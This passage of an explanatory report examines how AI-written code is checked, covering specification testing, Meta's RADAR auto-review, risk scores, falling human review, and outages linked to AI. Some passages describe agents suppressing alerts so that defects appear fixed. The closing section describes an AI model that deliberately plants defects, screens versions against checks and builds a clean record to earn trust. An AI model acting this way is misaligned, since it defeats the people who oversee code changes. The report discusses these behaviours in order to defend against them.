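| 5 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
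| 9 | No | Accepts | Rejects |

Testers can check a specification by planting bugs in the program, which produce wrong answers that the specification should reject. If a tester replaces the program with `m = INT_MAX` and the proof still succeeds, the specification does not rule out that bug. A failed proof is less informative, because the proof may only have needed a new hint. Testers can avoid this problem by running the specification on the altered program's outputs. They should also check that at least one realistic input satisfies the precondition, which would have exposed Kimina's impossible hypothesis.

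Wang and colleagues measured how well such test cases work by making 943 known changes to correct specifications. The tests detected 771 of the changes (81.8%). Of the 167 that passed every test, 72 strengthened a postcondition in a way the program still satisfied, so none of its correct outputs could contradict it. Invalid inputs are more useful if each breaks only one requirement. The tests missed another change, which removed the requirement that a number `N` be above 0, because every invalid input also broke a second requirement, such as that an array have length `N`.

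Passing the tests is weak evidence that a specification is complete. Only 63.2% of the accepted specifications that passed every available test were provably equivalent to the reference. Testing a specification also requires a way to tell which answers are wrong. Codeforces has a checker for each problem, but most company software has nothing comparable. A language model is a poor substitute for such a checker. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

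Comparing several specifications for the same function can show where to look for errors. For a function that finds the smallest number in an array, all 11 accepted specifications, from five models, required the result to be in the array. The reference specification did not, apparently because the clause was lost in a translation from Dafny. Restoring the clause made 10 of the 11 equivalent to the reference. Wang and colleagues used such patterns to select 61 suspicious references, and reviewers found likely defects in 36.

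### Is a specification easier to read than code?

The usual argument for proof is that a person has to read only the statement being proved, however long the program and the proof become. The clause missing from the maximum specification is easy to spot because the statement is one line long. A reader can also ignore how a program achieves its result, which is often the complicated part.

The saving is smaller than it looks if the statement depends on other definitions. In Fan and colleagues' list example, the precondition and postcondition take one line each, but they use a term whose definition takes several more. A single symbol can also matter a great deal, as `ℕ` did in Kimina's theorem.

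Fan and colleagues' study also gives some direct evidence that readers do not find specifications easy to judge. Pairs of researchers judged whether a model had changed the meaning of a function's code, and whether it had changed the meaning of the function's precondition and postcondition. Their agreement was 0.73 for code and 0.38 for specifications, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the judgement about specifications had four possible answers instead of two. Many disagreements arose because the original requirements were ambiguous.

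Reviewers may do better with examples than with formulas. They can judge whether 9 is an acceptable maximum of 3 and 5 without knowing any logic, and Meta's engineers needed only a few minutes to answer similar questions about changed behaviour. Once someone has approved a specification, a company can forbid the agent to edit it. Fan and colleagues note that this is safe but restrictive, because some programs cannot be proved correct until someone strengthens a specification.

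### Products with no agreed specification

The more serious objection is that there may be nothing definite to write down. Tolmach and Klaus list the decisions developers must make even for a queue that several threads share, including whether items always leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out, and which operations other threads can interrupt. Published standards settle many such questions for a compression format, but nobody has settled them for most of a social media app, and its designers may change their minds after watching people use it.

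Writing a specification can force a useful decision, but completing one takes a lot of work. Fan and colleagues cite four person-years of expert work to verify Amazon's authorisation engine, whose function is unusually narrow. If a product's behaviour changed every week, its specification would have to change as often, and each new version could introduce a new omission.

This objection is much weaker against partial specifications. A bank's staff may never agree on everything its app should do, but they can agree that a withdrawal must not increase a balance. That rule fits on one line, rarely changes and exposes the flaw in `withdraw`. A long model-written description of the whole function would be harder to review, because the reviewer would have to compare it with intentions that nobody had written down.

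## Deciding which AI-written changes a person must read

None of the checks described so far covers everything that people want from a product, and reviewers at Meta cannot keep up with the diffs they receive. Meta therefore uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to choose which diffs can land without a person reading them. The diffs that RADAR handles cause far fewer incidents than other diffs, but this is weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews them, because it selects the diffs that look safest.

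### From submission to landing

Suppose a coding agent submits a diff that deletes a function because no other code calls it. Adams and colleagues describe the stages that such a diff goes through:

1. *Author and source type.* RADAR identifies whether a person or an automated system wrote the diff and, if it was a system, which one. The later stages have different terms for each source.
2. *Eligibility.* Meta must already have approved the source, usually because its earlier diffs landed safely and caused little controversy.
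3. *Static rules.* The diff goes to a person if it touches open-source code, needs extra reviewers, or affects code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting.
4. *Diff Risk Score.* A machine-learning model ranks the diff by how likely it is to cause a production incident, a serious failure in running software. A threshold of P20 admits only the 20% of diffs with the lowest risk.
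5. *Language-model review.* A reviewing agent called Automated Code Review reads the changed code and looks for signs of safety and risk.
6. *Final validation.* The diff must also pass deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same diff. It then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and lands.

A diff that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

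RADAR relies on the language model to determine what an edit does, because the static rules and basic risk data cannot. Automated Code Review treats some kinds of change as safe, including deleting dead code, formatting, adding tests or logging, and refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. Signs of risk include an apparent bug, a security flaw, and a change that would take a lot of effort to review. The agent accepts a diff only if every change in it belongs to a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

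Sorting changes into these categories takes judgement. For example, improved error handling counts as a safe pattern, but a reviewer could mistake a fix that merely discards an error, like one of FlowAgent's, for an improvement. A confidence of 8 out of 10 also doesn't mean that 80% of such verdicts are right. Checking that would require comparing the verdicts with what happened afterwards, and Adams and colleagues report outcomes only for RADAR as a whole.

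### Terms for each kind of author

Meta has different terms for four sources of diffs. Each organisation within the company can set its own thresholds, so the ones below are typical values.

| Source | What Meta vets beforehand | Diff Risk Score | Language model reads each diff | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic edits | The program that makes the edits | No check | No | None |
| AI-generated edits | The configuration of the tool | P20 | Yes | None |
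| RACER tasks | The task's record over 60 days | P20, or P50 for tasks with a strong record | Yes | 10 to 2,000 diffs per task |
| Human authors | The author's role and experience | P5 | Yes | None |

Deterministic edits come from a codemod, a program that applies fixed rules to make the same kind of change throughout a codebase, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. Because the rules determine every edit, Meta reviews the codemod once and lets its diffs skip both the risk score and the language model. That review matters because a mistake in the codemod could recur in every file it edits. Edits written by a language model can differ from file to file, so each diff has to pass on its own.

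RACER, the agent that makes routine code changes at Meta, works from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for particular tasks. Meta judges each runbook by its own history over the previous 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number of diffs. If two runbooks make identical changes but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that one. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas.

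A clean record is reassuring only if it covers enough diffs. If a runbook has landed 1,000 diffs without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 clean diffs in a row would happen about 5% of the time. At the highest limit of 2,000 diffs a day, that rate would mean about six incidents a day. Meta can pause a runbook as soon as incidents appear, but that helps only with faults that show up quickly.

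RADAR applies its strictest risk threshold to human authors, probably because a person's diff could do almost anything, whereas a runbook repeats one narrow task. Authors must also have a suitable role and be on an on-call rota, so that someone who knows the system can respond if it fails. An eligible diff can land immediately, and a colleague reads it afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives that later reading. The author can still ask for a human review at any point.

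One organisation at Meta has relaxed the score threshold for automated diffs so far that it effectively no longer filters them, and the organisation relies on the language model's review instead. Any blind spots shared by the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it therefore matter more.

### What the risk score can learn from past incidents

Meta first built the Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday sales when the company holds back changes because usage is high and fewer engineers are available. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers trained it on past diffs, some of which had caused severe incidents. The version in use at the time was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted predictors to estimate a probability. Its dozen or so predictors included the number of files changed,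 the author's experience with those files, their programming language, and whether earlier incidents involved them.

This version had no access to the code, so it could give a high score to a diff that only added a comment to a file with a bad history, and a low score to a dangerous edit in a file without one. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained language models on each diff's title, test plan and code. They ranked past diffs by risk and counted how many of the incidents came from the riskiest ones. The right-hand column is calculated from their comparison with the regression.

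| Diffs held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Predictors that work at one company may not work at another. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, and reports that including counts of added and deleted lines made the model's predictions worse. The history used to train such a model also becomes outdated. For instance, a score based on the author's experience with a file needs a new definition of experience when the author is an agent.

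### Why selected diffs would be safer without any review

By the time of Adams and colleagues' paper, RADAR had processed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, reviewing up to 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed diffs had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the production incident rate.

These comparisons set diffs that RADAR had chosen for their low risk against the diffs that remained. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a model that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of the ones that cause incidents. Dividing each group's share of incidents by its share of diffs gives its relative risk:

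```text
riskiest 10%:   60% of incidents / 10% of diffs  =  6.0
other 90%:      40% of incidents / 90% of diffs  =  0.44

6.0 / 0.44  =  13.5
```

Before any review, the riskiest tenth of diffs is 13.5 times as incident-prone as the rest. If a company approved the other 90% without review, they would still have far fewer incidents per diff than the ones it sent to people. With the 2024 regression, the riskier half of Meta's diffs accounted for 84.6% of incidents and the safer half for 15.4%, so selection alone gave the riskier half about 5.5 times the incident rate of the safer half.

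A better ranking can produce an even larger gap. On 2024 data, Prime Video's model flagged 78.8% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged had caused incidents. About 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents. If the test data had the same proportion, the model would clear about 9,575 of every 10,000 changes, and about 106 of those (1.1%) would cause incidents. The flagged changes would be 84 times as likely to cause incidents as the cleared ones, again without any review. The team had not yet tried the model during live events.

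Selection could therefore account for much or all of RADAR's one-fiftieth rate, especially since the static rules and the language model also favour harmless kinds of change. The language model may well catch real bugs too, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Adams and colleagues report very small p-values, which rule out chance but not selection as the explanation for the differences. They acknowledge that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random.

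A fairer test would send a random half of the diffs that RADAR approved to human reviewers as well. Incidents might be too rare for this to work. If other diffs caused one incident per 1,000 (a made-up figure), RADAR's would cause one per 50,000, and a trial with all 535,290 diffs would produce about five incidents in each half. Such a trial could detect only a very large effect from human review. It could more easily count the defects that reviewers found, which would measure what a company misses by not reading the diffs.

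Several other details make the published figures harder to interpret:

- *The denominator.* The rates are shares of the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. If only the diffs it landed could cause harm, and the comparison group contained only landed diffs, the rates per landed diff would be about 1.6 times as high. That would put reverts at roughly half the rate of other diffs and incidents at one thirty-first.
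- *The threshold.* Meta relaxed RADAR's risk threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues give no earlier approval rate, and their safety figures cover all 535,290 diffs together, so the figures cannot show whether incidents became more common after the change.
- *The incidents themselves.* Experts at Meta examined the incidents and, if an ambiguous footnote means what it seems to, judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They made this judgement after the fact. If it is right, incidents are also a poor measure of what human review contributes, because people catch other kinds of problem.
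- *The time saved.* Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". No time can fall by more than 100%. They may mean that diffs with human reviewers took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's median about 77% lower. Their other figure, a 35% fall in median review time, is at least possible.

### Fewer readers at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from another company about what happens when people read less of the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by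 which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. Automated review filled much of the gap.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

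Reverts fell slightly as a share of all the changes developers made over the period. This is different from the share of changes that were later reverted, although the two should usually move together. He et al. also found that after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase within two weeks than a new feature.

They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is better evidence than RADAR's because it covers the company's changes in general, not just those a filter judged safe. It doesn't cover slower kinds of damage, because somebody must notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it, and people now look at less of the code. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than changes overall, but He and colleagues had no records of the bugs, so they could not tell whether the fixes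 addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They also had no data on incidents.

Human attention to code changes has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes with a trace of AI use and 46% for changes without one. Some of the changes without a trace probably involved AI too, since many uses leave none.

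### Outages that newspapers linked to AI

Severe outages are easier to notice than slow damage, but their causes are often disputed. Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. During one of them, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages.

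Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule based on who wrote the code would have classed this change as human. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty at Meta, where people use AI in diffs that count as their own. How much damage a change could do is a more reliable basis for deciding who must read it. According to an internal note that Roytburg cites, Amazon planned to add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most critical parts of its shop. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day programme in which every change to 335 critical systems needed two reviews.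 That rule applied no matter who or what wrote the change. The *Financial Times* also reported a rule based on authorship, under which senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon denied having such a rule.

In an earlier case, a disruption hit Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of a *Financial Times* report, a senior employee said engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon disputed that its AI tools were to blame.

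In November 2026, several American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages within days of one another. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a senator's office linked them to botched security patches. In this account, AI had found flaws faster than staff could safely fix them, so the weak point was hurried testing of the patches, regardless of who wrote them. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated a similar claim unproven because it came from three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations. The case is stronger for one of the banks, Bank of America, whose chief executive later blamed its glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI, as Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

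Microsoft says an outage it had in the same month did not involve AI agents, but the outage shows a weakness in judging changes by their recent record. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, traces it to a fix Microsoft had released in July, which contained a bug that made servers lock up under a particular kind of load. That load did not occur for more than three months, so a 60-day record like the one Meta requires of its runbooks would have shown no incident.

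Outage counts alone cannot show whether AI-written changes are riskier than human-written ones. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey in which four in five organisations reported outages caused by AI code, but most large organisations have also had outages caused by human code. If AI writes 80% of a company's changes and causes 80% of its outages, its changes are as likely to cause an outage, on average, as those written by people.

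### Who can loosen the checks

A company also needs to control who can alter the checks. At Meta, each organisation can choose its own risk thresholds and decide which automated sources may land diffs. Anyone who can edit those settings can change how much code goes unread. For instance, moving a threshold from P20 to P50 lets two and a half times as many diffs past that stage.

The same applies to analysis rules, tests and suppressed alerts. An agent that can edit all of these can get a diff accepted without fixing the defect. If an agent may suppress alerts, as the one in Joos and colleagues' study could, a company that counts only open alerts cannot tell a suppressed defect from a repaired one. It would need to record every suppression with a reason and the name of the person who allowed it.

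A simple safeguard is to require a person's approval for any change to the checks. The approvers should not be under pressure to land more diffs. RADAR has a partial version of this rule, which prevents runbooks with words such as "test" in their names from landing diffs that no person has read. A runbook called "clean up fixtures" could alter test data without triggering the rule, so a rule based on which files a diff changes would be more reliable than one based on the runbook's name.

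### Who answers for a change nobody read

When something fails, a person has to diagnose the fault, undo the change and prevent a repeat. Code review used to mean that at least two people, the author and a reviewer, knew the change. If an agent writes a change and no one reads it, there may be nobody who knows it.

Putting a reviewer's name on a diff doesn't by itself ensure that the reviewer understands it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but a reviewer who approves a diff without understanding it can be blamed for a failure they weren't able to prevent. Amit Shah, who runs a software company, told Forlini that whoever approves an AI-recommended patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems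 it touches". Forlini adds that the tool may have overstated the danger, or managers may have pressed staff to move quickly, so it is hard to say how much of the responsibility belongs to the approver.

A person can instead be responsible for the source of the changes. The owner of a runbook that lands 2,000 diffs a day cannot know every diff, but can know the runbook's task, which code it may touch and how to stop it. The owner would need a record of the prompt, the model version, the checks that ran and the thresholds in force. Without the model version, nobody could tell whether a runbook's good results came from the current model or an earlier one.

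The company could learn what its filters let through, without waiting for an incident, by having people read a random sample of the unread diffs. If they carefully read 300 and found no serious defect, the true rate of serious defects among unread diffs would probably be below 1%. At a company that lands 10,000 unread diffs a day, that could still mean up to 100 defective ones a day, so a small sample can expose a bad filter but cannot prove that a filter is very good.

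Sampling would also preserve some of the knowledge that engineers gain from reading one another's code. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of this knowledge acceptable for now, because the diffs RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review. They expect this could change as RADAR covers more of the code.

### Defects that someone intends

Meta trained the Diff Risk Score on accidents, and most analysers are designed to catch honest mistakes. But a dishonest employee, an outsider with stolen access, or an AI model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend can deliberately introduce a defect, and can choose one that the checks are likely to miss.

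Detection rates for accidental defects do not carry over to deliberate ones. Suppose a check catches 90% of accidental defects of some kind. An author who can run the check privately can discard every version it flags and submit one that passes. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 65% of the time. A risk score has a similar weakness, because an author who knows what low-risk diffs look like can imitate them. A good track record is also less informative, since an author can behave well until the record is long enough to earn trust.

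When an AI may be planting defects deliberately, guarantees that hold for every input, such as those from a sound analysis or a checked proof, are more reliable than statistical ones, though the AI can still look for gaps in the assumptions or the specification. Access limits do not rely on detecting defects. For example, an agent without permission to change payment code cannot plant a defect there directly.

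Human reviewers can also miss deliberate defects, because they learn mainly from honest mistakes and many now approve changes without comment. Random audits have an advantage over fixed rules because an author cannot predict which diffs someone will read closely. Revert and incident rates reveal little about the risk of deliberate defects, because a defect that works as intended may cause neither a revert nor an incident.
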